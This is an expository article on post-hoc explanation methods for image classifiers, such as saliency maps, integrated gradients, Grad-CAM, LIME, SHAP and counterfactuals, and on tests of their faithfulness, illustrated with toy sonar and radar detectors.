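The choice of cover also matters, because a dark square on a sonar image could itself look like a shadow. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that altered images can be unnatural, and that a score may fall only because the network never saw anything like them in training.

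### Following the gradient

A gradient measures how fast the score changes as each pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels. The size of a pixel's weight then shows how important the pixel is. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights are the derivatives of the score. The saliency of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ for label $c$ is the size of its derivative,

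$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right| \text{ at } I_0.$$

A single backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for every pixel, so the method is very fast. A bright spot on the map marks a pixel where a small change would affect the score a lot. Because the formula drops the derivative's sign, the map does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

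At the toy image with everything present, the derivatives are $0.5 + 0.3C = 0.8$ for the vehicle, 0.1 for the shadow and $0.3T = 0.3$ for the background. These match the occlusion figures because the toy score changes at a constant rate as any one region fades out. Real networks' scores don't change so evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its single input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would assign the input no importance, although the input is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. The same can happen when a network's score for a mine is already at its maximum. Small changes to the mine no longer affect the score, and the map may highlight irrelevant pixels.

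Gradient maps also tend to be speckled. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, shows that if the gradients keep their signs when averaged, the result is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier. The map looks cleaner, but it describes a slightly different function from the one that produced the label.

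Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with the flat regions. It starts from a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any evidence, moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The attributions add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

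For the toy detector, we can use a baseline in which all three regions are absent. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, each region has the value $\alpha$. The vehicle's gradient there is $0.5 + 0.3\alpha$, which averages 0.65 over the whole line. The background's gradient is $0.3\alpha$, which averages 0.15, and the shadow's is always 0.1. These averages are the attributions, and they add up to 0.9. The 0.3 that the vehicle and the background produce together now counts once, split equally between them.

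A different baseline gives different attributions. If the baseline is the same dirt track without the vehicle or its shadow, the vehicle gets 0.80, the shadow 0.10 and the background 0. The background is the same in the baseline and the image, so it cannot account for any of the difference between their scores.

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline. This would be a poor choice for sonar or radar, where shadows are nearly black. If a pixel is black in both the image and the baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, and the pixel gets no attribution no matter how much the network relies on the shadow. Sarpong and Commey warn that an all-black baseline often causes trouble because black pixels are features too, and they list alternatives such as an average image or a sample of training images.

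### Grad-CAM

Individual pixels mean little, but the later layers of an image network represent patterns closer to things that people recognise. These networks typically contain convolutional layers, each of which produces a set of feature maps. A feature map is a coarse grid whose values show how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into one heat map.

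1. Compute the gradient of the score $y^c$ for label $c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$.
2. Average the gradients over each map's $Z$ cells, which gives the map a single weight, $\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$.
3. Add up the maps using these weights and set negative results to zero, $L^c = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$.

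Software then enlarges the result, which may be a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, and draws it over the image.

Suppose one feature map responds to straight metal edges and has a weight of 2, while another responds to rough ground and has a weight of −1. If the first has the value 0.9 over the vehicle and the second has the value 0.8 over the background, the weighted sums are 1.8 for the vehicle and −0.8 for the background. The method discards negative values, so the heat map colours the vehicle and leaves the background blank. An operator might conclude that the background played no part, when by this calculation it counted against the label. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want only the evidence for a label, and because without this step the maps sometimes highlight more than the labelled object.

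The averaging in the second step also loses information. A pattern gets the same weight wherever it appears, even if the network uses it only near the centre of the image.

Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps are normally computed from a label's raw score rather than the 0.93 that the operator sees, which also depends on the other labels' scores. If an object's rounded outline raised the scores for "mine" and "rock" equally, it would not favour either label, but the map for "mine" could still highlight it.

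### Fitting a simple model to the classifier

LIME treats the classifier as a black box that it can run as often as it likes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They then make many copies of the image with random patches greyed out and record the classifier's score for each copy. Finally they fit a linear function $g$, which predicts the score from the patches that are present, by minimising

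$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2.$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, and the weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the explanation readable by limiting the number of patches it can use, for instance to ten.

If all eight possible copies on the toy detector get equal weight, the coefficients are 0.65 for the vehicle, 0.10 for the shadow and 0.15 for the background. If nearly all the weight goes to the original and the copies with one region missing, the coefficients approach 0.80, 0.10 and 0.30. Whoever sets up LIME chooses how quickly the weights fall, which affects how large the background's coefficient is, probably without realising it. The equal-weight version also predicts a score of 0.825 for the original image, whose true score is 0.9. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest giving users an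 estimate of how well the simple model fits, which would at least let them see errors of this kind.

No choice of patch weights can explain a classification that depends on a property of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Every patch is sepia, so the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the label. The same problem would arise if a network recognised mine images by the contrast of one navy's sonar, which is possible with Natarajan and Nambiar's data.

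### Sharing out the score

Shapley values come from a problem in game theory that Lloyd Shapley solved in 1953, namely how to divide a joint payoff fairly among players who contributed to it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of an input as the players and the classifier's score as the payoff. Their method is called SHAP. The attribution of part $i$, out of $M$ parts in all, is

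$$\phi_i = \sum_{R} \frac{|R|!\,(M - |R| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\big],$$

where $R$ runs over all sets of the other parts and $v(R)$ is the score when only the parts in $R$ are present. In words, the parts arrive one at a time in random order, and each receives the average amount by which its arrival changes the score.

The toy detector's three regions can be added in six orders. In three of them, the vehicle comes before the background, and the background contributes 0.3. In the other three, the background comes before the vehicle and contributes nothing, so the 0.3 is credited to the vehicle. Averaged over all six orders, the background contributes 0.15, the vehicle 0.65 and the shadow 0.10. The mine classifier needs only a highlight or a shadow, so whichever is added first gets the whole 0.9. Each averages 0.45, whereas occlusion gave both zero.

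Shapley values don't always agree with integrated gradients. For example, if the score is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3 with baselines of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because raising the second would make no difference. Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed integrated gradients and prefer them, admit that choosing between these results is "somewhat subjective".

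Lundberg and Lee prove that, once $v$ is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they add up to the score, a missing part gets nothing, and a part's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much in every combination. With its usual weights, LIME can violate the first or third property, but with a particular set of weights the same fitting procedure yields Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, a common version of SHAP, estimates them this way. Estimation is necessary because even 20 parts have more than a million combinations, so for images people usually work with patches and sample the combinations.

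The proof leaves open what $v$ should be, since most networks cannot process an image with a piece missing. One option replaces the missing piece with pieces from other images, whether or not they fit. Another averages only over images that are consistent with the pieces that remain. Suppose that half of all radar images contain a vehicle, that a vehicle always comes with its shadow and never appears without it, and that half of all images contain a dirt track, independently of the vehicle. With replacement, the vehicle gets 0.36, the shadow 0.05 and the background 0.11. With consistent images only, the vehicle and the shadow get 0.20 each and the background gets 0.125. (These add up to less than 0.9 because they explain the difference from an average image.)

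The second calculation gives the shadow as much credit as the vehicle because seeing the shadow guarantees that the vehicle is there. It would do so even if the detector ignored shadows. The first calculation follows the detector's formula, but it relies on images of shadows without vehicles. Lundberg and Lee define their values in the second way, then suggest estimating them by assuming that the parts are independent, which amounts to using the first. According to Sarpong and Commey, specialists still disagree about which to use.

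### Why the background's share doubles

| Method | Vehicle | Shadow | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion or plain gradient | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Integrated gradients, all-absent baseline | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients, empty-track baseline | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Shapley values, all-absent baseline | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The background's attribution is 0.30 under occlusion and 0.15 under Shapley values for the same detector. Both figures are correct. Occlusion measures how far the score would fall if only the background disappeared, while Shapley values divide the whole score among the regions. The empty-track baseline isolates what changed when a vehicle drove onto the track. Sarpong and Commey say of a similar example that the methods "answer different comparison questions".

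The operator heading for the forest needs the first answer, because the vehicle will be there without the track. Someone who read 0.15 off a Shapley map might expect a score of 0.75 in the forest, but the detector would give 0.6. Heat maps are not normally labelled with the question they answer, so the operator sees only a moderately coloured background.

Real networks produce larger disagreements. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that they ranked the features identically. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) traces such differences to assumptions about what an explanation is. Grad-CAM, for instance, was justified partly by how well it locates objects. That test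 is reasonable for a tool that finds objects, but a map can score well by highlighting the object even if the classifier used something else.

### What would have changed the label

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a person who was denied a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. For an image, the explanation is a second, similar image that the classifier labels differently.

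Wachter and colleagues took the idea of counterfactual explanations partly from the theory of knowledge. They adapt the sensitivity condition, which says that someone who knows $p$ would not believe $p$ if $p$ were false. They argue that a reason $q$ explains the belief when the person would not believe $p$ if $q$ were false. For a sonar classifier, $q$ might be that the shadow is longer than the highlight, and $p$ that the object is a mine.

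The change makes the condition much easier to check because it concerns only the classifier, but whether the condition is met no longer depends on what is on the seabed. Wachter and colleagues say that such statements need not reflect reality, and give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. A counterfactual can show that the classifier would not have applied the label "mine" if the shadow had been shorter. This would make the label sensitive to the presence of a mine only if the shadow would have been shorter without the mine, but a rock in the same place might cast one just as long.

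To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for a new input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ measures the distance from the original. The first term pushes the output towards the target and the second keeps the change small. The computer increases $\lambda$ until the output is close enough. There is often more than one solution. If the toy detector raises an alarm at scores above 0.7, removing the vehicle would cancel the alarm, but so would removing the background. An operator who saw only the first counterfactual would never learn about the dirt track.

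For images, the smallest change that flips a network's label is often a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, which people can barely see. Security researchers use the same kind of search to fool classifiers. Wachter and colleagues say these faint changes work because the altered images lie slightly outside the range of real ones. They say that counterfactuals will not be reliable explanations for images until researchers can describe that range better.

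In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) raise the related objection that a counterfactual may come from a region where the label is an accident of training, because a classifier labels even inputs unlike anything in its training data. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example and the classifier gives the same label at every point along the path. A sonar image altered so that the classifier labels it "rock" would be justified if someone could gradually transform it into a real training image of a rock without the label changing.

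Laugel and colleagues looked for unjustified counterfactuals in five combinations of data and classifier, all using tabular data such as flower measurements and criminal records. Between 29% and 81% of the cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. They then ran three existing search methods on cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Depending on the method and the data, between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals they found were justified. The tests did not include images, so the figures for sonar could be quite different.

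An unjustified counterfactual can still be perfectly faithful, because the classifier would give the altered image the new label, but it is not connected to any known rock. An engineer looking for flaws in the classifier would find it useful, but an operator could wrongly think it shows how rocks differ from mines.

### Concepts and similar training images

Concept-based explanations try to identify the patterns that a network used. Some test how strongly the network responds to a concept chosen in advance, such as stripes, and need example images of it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that looks for concepts the network has already learned.

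The explanations build on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score at the output and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed, so the shares in every layer add up to the score. Achtibat and colleagues do this for one feature map at a time and block the others, which gives each feature map its own heat map and its own share of the score. To find out what a feature map stands for, they collect the images in which it contributed most to the label, and a person names what these images have in common.

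One example is a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. An ordinary heat map highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. The concept method separates a "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head from "dots" on the body, and shows that the dotted texture mattered most. The researchers chose these names and describe them as subjective, so someone else looking at the same images might call the "red spot" a stripe.

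Other methods explain a label by pointing to images in the training data. The simplest version shows the training images that the network represents most similarly to the new one. A more demanding version looks for the training images that influenced the label. A training image's influence is the difference between the score from the network trained on all the images and the score from a network trained without that one. Measuring this directly requires retraining the network for each image, which is practical for 167 mines but not for a million photographs. Laugel and colleagues describe work from 2015 that found influential neighbours by retraining, which is why they do not count it as post-hoc.

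Unlike a heat map, a similar training image comes with a label that a person assigned, ideally after a diver had inspected the object. An operator who sees five confirmed mines next to the new echo can judge how closely they resemble it, which gives some evidence about the object as well as about the classifier. However, the network still selects the images using its own measure of similarity. If that measure responds mainly to the make of sonar, all five could be mines recorded with the same equipment as the new echo, and they would look convincing whatever the new object was.

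### Explanations in words

Vision-language models accept an image and a question and write an answer. An operator could ask one whether a sonar image shows a mine and receive a paragraph about a cylindrical object with a long shadow. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the image and the text so far. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning is not strictly post-hoc, since it can influence the answer, but an operator would read it for the same purpose.

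Unlike a heat map, a written explanation can name a feature. But the model generates it like any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model reached its answer. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which the written reasoning did not match the final answer. It also mentions explanations that describe details not in the image, and models that rely more on the wording of the question than on the image.

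Researchers have applied Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP to these models, but the methods were designed for a single output, while a written answer contains many. Gong and colleagues compute a separate map for each token. The score of a token is partly a sum of contributions from earlier tokens and from patches of the image. The direct contribution of patch $p$ is

$$c_p = \sum_{l,j} \alpha_{l,j,p}\,u_{l,j,p}.$$

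Here $\alpha_{l,j,p}$ is the attention weight, already computed by the model, that component $j$ of layer $l$ gives the patch, and $u_{l,j,p}$ is how much the patch's information would raise the token's score at full weight. Gong and colleagues keep only positive contributions, as in Grad-CAM. They also trace how information passes from the image to the written reasoning and from there to the answer. Their method needs no extra runs of the model, but it leaves out indirect contributions, and they concede that slower methods may be more faithful.

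They then used the maps to train the model. People drew boxes around the parts of 8,080 images that mattered for a question, and the model received a higher reward when more of its map fell inside the box. This may well teach a model to use the right part of the image. It also makes a well-placed map less informative after training, because the model was rewarded directly for producing such maps.

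### Where, but not what

A saliency map marks regions of an image but does not show which property of a region the network responded to. When a map highlights the Northern Flicker's head, the network may have responded to the red of the stripe, its shape or its position next to the eye. Achtibat and colleagues also show three portraits from which a network estimated people's ages, and the maps highlight the eyes in all three. The concept method attributed the youngest estimate to large irises and round eyes, the middle one to visible eyebrows and more of the white of the eye, and the oldest to wrinkles and tear sacs. Someone who saw only the heat maps would have seen nearly the same explanation for each of these different estimates.

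Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limit in Grad-CAM. Their map finds the cat in a photograph, but they say it leaves unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They combine it with a sharper gradient-based map that highlights the stripes and pointed ears. The combined map narrows the possibilities, but the viewer still has to guess whether the network used the stripes' colour, spacing or outline.

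Saliency maps help even less with objects that the classifier missed. If a mine is present but the score for "mine" is close to zero, the integrated gradients for that label add up to roughly zero, as they could on bare sand. Individual patches may still have positive and negative values that cancel out. Display software often rescales a map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour, which can make weak evidence look as bright as a strong detection.

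The operator may never see that map. The mine classifier that raised 670 alarms in 10,000 contacts also missed 20 mines, which were among the 9,330 contacts with no alarm. If the software explains the label it chose, say "seafloor", the map will colour whatever raised the score for that label, probably the sand around the mine.

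## Whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning

A person can see whether a heat map falls on the object, but not whether the classifier used the area the map marks. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car photographed on a road. If the classifier relied partly on the road, a faithful map would mark the road too, and so would score worse when compared with a hand-drawn outline of the car. The paper also shows a photograph of sheep in which a classifier detected a cow. The map for "cow" falls on a black sheep. The map may accurately show what the classifier mistook for a cow, even though it looks wrong to a viewer.

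Nobody has a list of correct explanations to check against, so researchers test maps indirectly. They alter the network or the image and see whether the map or the score changes as it should.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks where brightness changes sharply. Some popular saliency maps closely resembled that output, even though an edge detector has no access to any classifier.

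"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested which methods did more than trace edges. It replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same throughout cannot have been describing it.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM, the combined map that Selvaraju and colleagues used to pick out a tiger cat's stripes and pointed ears, also hardly changed. The stripes would probably have appeared on that map even if the network had learned nothing about cats.

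For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible in the integrated gradients map after several stages of scrambling. But the signs of the attributions, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, lost all relation to the original almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which copies the picture into the map. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out this multiplication, integrated gradients responded to the scrambling. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on its settings and on whether the display shows the signs.

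In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label, so a viewer could not have told from the map that the labels were meaningless.

Researchers still use the scrambling test, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). But the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing it as a necessary condition, and it is a weak one. A random pattern computed from the network's weights would pass, because it would change with every scramble, but it would explain nothing. Grad-CAM also passes, although in Draelos and Carin's photograph it coloured only the plant when other parts of the image had also contributed.

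### Deleting what the map marks

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two tests that use the classifier's own score. The deletion test blanks out pixels from most to least important according to the map, and plots the score. If the map is right, the score should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. If the map is right, the score should rise quickly.

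The two tests can disagree even on the toy radar detector, whose score is $0.5T + 0.1S + 0.3TC$ for vehicle $T$, shadow $S$ and background $C$. Shapley values rank the background above the shadow, while integrated gradients with the empty-track baseline reverse that order.

| Ranking | Score during deletion | Score during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, background, shadow | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 |
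| Vehicle, shadow, background | 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 |

The second ranking scores better on the deletion test because the background adds nothing once the vehicle is removed, while the first scores better on the insertion test because the background adds 0.3 when the vehicle is present. The operator taking the detector into a forest needs the first ranking, but the deletion test would lead them to choose the second. Neither test distinguishes the occlusion map from the Shapley map, because both maps rank the regions in the same order, even though one attributes twice as much of the score to the background.

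*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes a more general bias, in which deletion favours maps that pick out small regions sharply and insertion favours maps that are more spread out. The choice of test can also affect which network scores better. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) compares a network trained on captions of bird photographs with one trained on species labels. The caption-trained network scored better when the most salient regions were removed first, while the label-trained network scored slightly better when the least salient regions were removed first.

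Both tests share occlusion's problem of giving the classifier unnatural images. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval patch restored to a plain canvas may look like a balloon, so they use a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion, they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred gaps from the surroundings.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network correctly labelled 76.68% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of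 the information needed for the labels, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

Their own test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore includes retraining. They remove the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network from scratch, and measure its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy is supposed to indicate a better map. They tried 18 methods on three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each setting.

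Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random, and ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. Squaring SmoothGrad's noisy maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, beat random choice by a wide margin, though Hooker and colleagues could not say why.

These results damaged the reputation of gradient methods, but *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of retrained networks, not the network the map is meant to explain. Its scores therefore indicate how well a method finds the important features of the dataset. Suppose a mine classifier uses only the highlight, and a faithful map marks only the highlight. Once the highlight is removed, a new network can learn to recognise mines by their shadows, and its accuracy may barely fall. ROAR would then give the faithful map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that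 redundant features are a problem and suggest removing pixels in several stages, so that a sudden drop in accuracy shows when the last redundant feature has gone.

### The shape of the hole

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another way a good map can fail ROAR. A classifier might report whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so ROAR blanks it out. The retrained network can then classify the image by the position of the blank area, so its accuracy does not fall.

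To test how much the pattern of removed pixels reveals about a picture's class, researchers trained networks on masks that show only where pixels were removed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks trained on one method's masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for networks trained on the whole photographs.

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours (1/6 for each of the four adjacent pixels and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones) and adds a little noise. This made the tests much more consistent. Eight explanation methods were ranked twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a fixed filling colour and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings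 was −0.01. With the new filling, it was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also nearly matched, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. Testing one method then took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

A consistent test can still give better scores to explanations that are no more informative about the classifier. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished heat maps and tested them again. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the classifier, but it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD.

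The likely reason is that a blurred map removes solid patches, whereas a speckled one removes scattered pixels that a network can reconstruct from their neighbours. In a test on bird photographs that chose which pixels to remove without using the classifier, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy after losing a random half of the pixels, but only 28% after losing a random rectangle of the same area. This may also explain part of Hooker and colleagues' unexplained result, since they noticed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects.

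### Breast scans in September 2026

The classifier in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* is a transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them using attention weights. Attention masking excludes a patch from this exchange, so the researchers can remove part of a scan without painting over it in an artificial colour.

They used 1,022 MRI scans, each of one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained the classifier on 792 scans, validated it on 114 and tested it on 116. It gave the correct label for 57% of the test scans. It was better at separating malignant scans from the rest, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

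The researchers removed patches in steps of 5% and recorded the classifier's confidence. They compared attention masking with filling the patches with black, white, or the lowest intensity in the scan. The black and white values lay outside the range of any test scan. The table gives the average confidence during deletion, so lower is better.

| Method | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
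|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(Gradient Attention Rollout, Grad-SAM and GMAR combine attention weights with gradients in different ways. Elsewhere the paper gives GMAR's figure under attention masking as 0.445.)

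Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead in all four columns, and wherever they swap places their confidence intervals overlap. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of explanation methods depends strongly on how patches are removed. The removal method matters much more for whether the test can distinguish a good map from a random one. The best explanation method beats random order by only 0.009 with black patches, compared with 0.176 with attention masking. A hospital that tested its heat maps with black patches could easily conclude that none of them was useful.

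Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM does worse than Grad-CAM in every column. Their proof that it is faithful covers only certain convolutional networks, and this classifier is a transformer.

The top methods ranked in a similar order on insertion, which used attention masking. Average confidence, where higher is better, was 0.637 for Grad-CAM, 0.621 for Gradient Attention Rollout and 0.505 for random order. Grad-SAM and GMAR had clearly beaten random order on deletion, but on insertion they scored barely above it, at 0.525 and 0.531. When the researchers counted only the first 30% of deleted patches, where lower scores are better, Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better than Grad-CAM, at 0.110 against 0.117.

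Averaging the maps over all three labels, so that they were no longer specific to one, raised Grad-CAM's deletion figure from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the figure for random order. Two methods that use only attention, and so are not specific to any label, scored 0.407 and 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage over them therefore came from computing a map for one label.

A doctor could not have picked the better maps by eye. On the malignant scan shown in the paper, every label-specific method highlighted the lesion, even though their scores differed. On a scan without a lesion, the two leading methods produced noticeably different maps. The study covers only one task and one network of moderate accuracy. A map can be faithful to a poor classifier, as the paper says, but a better classifier might use the scans differently, and other methods might then score best.

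### Three measures with three winners

Even with a perfect way to remove part of an image, evaluators would still have to choose what to measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three common measures. In each, $s(x)$ is the score of the original input $x$ for its predicted label.

Infidelity tests whether the attributions predict changes in the score. If $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is the amount subtracted from each part of the input, then

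$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the drop in score that the attributions predict, and the bracketed term is the actual drop. The measure averages the squared error over a chosen set of changes, so lower is better.

The other two measures apply to a selected region $R$, for instance the brightest part of a heat map. Sufficiency compares the full score with the score when only the region remains, written $x^R$:

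$$\text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^R).$$

Lower is better, because a sufficient region keeps most of the score. Comprehensiveness compares the full score with the score when the region is gone, written $x^{\setminus R}$:

$$\text{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

Here higher is better, because the score should collapse without the region.

Suppose a sonar image scores 0.9 for "mine". One map marks the shadow and another marks the highlight.

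| Marked region | Score of region alone | Sufficiency | Score without region | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Highlight | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The map that marks the shadow does better on sufficiency, and the map that marks the highlight does better on comprehensiveness. These results are compatible because the highlight adds little to the score by itself but a lot when combined with the surrounding sand, as the image without the shadow still scores 0.8.

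Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example model has four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. They compare three sets of attributions, selecting the two highest-ranked features from each to measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
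|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation ranks best on each measure. Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it ranks last on the other two measures. This happens even though the model is ordinary, in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

Even within one measure, the choice of which changes to test can reverse which explanation scores better. On the toy radar detector, the occlusion map has an infidelity of zero if the test removes one region at a time. If the test removes the vehicle and the background together, the occlusion map predicts that the detector's output will fall by 1.1, but it falls by 0.8. The Shapley map predicts the fall from this joint removal exactly but is wrong about the single removals.

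Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation makes a true claim about the model, but a heat map has no stated claim. A highlighted shadow could mean that the label depends on the shadow, or that the shadow alone would have been enough for the label. Evaluators have to decide how to interpret the map, which altered inputs to try, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the explanation's purpose should guide these choices.

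They apply this to US lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. Shapley values give each of the first two factors 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the enquiries. But correcting an error in the credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4. If the notice is supposed to help applicants find errors that matter, it leaves out the two factors most useful to check.

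Imprecision cannot be the only reason the measures disagree, because they also disagree in the example with four features, where every figure is exact. A more serious objection is that a faithful explanation should describe the computation inside the model, not only how its score responds to altered inputs. Shanklin and colleagues recognise this as a possible rival view of faithfulness, but the measures they analyse all rely on scores. They also leave out tests that change the model, such as ROAR. Their conclusion is therefore about one large family of tests.

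### Which test suits the operator

Sufficiency is the best measure for an operator who plans to check the label by judging whether the marked region shows a mine, because if the region alone would have produced the same label, the operator and the classifier are judging the same evidence. In the sonar example, even the better region keeps only 0.3 of the original 0.9. The operator needs that figure as well as the ranking, because the best map available may still leave out most of what the classifier used.

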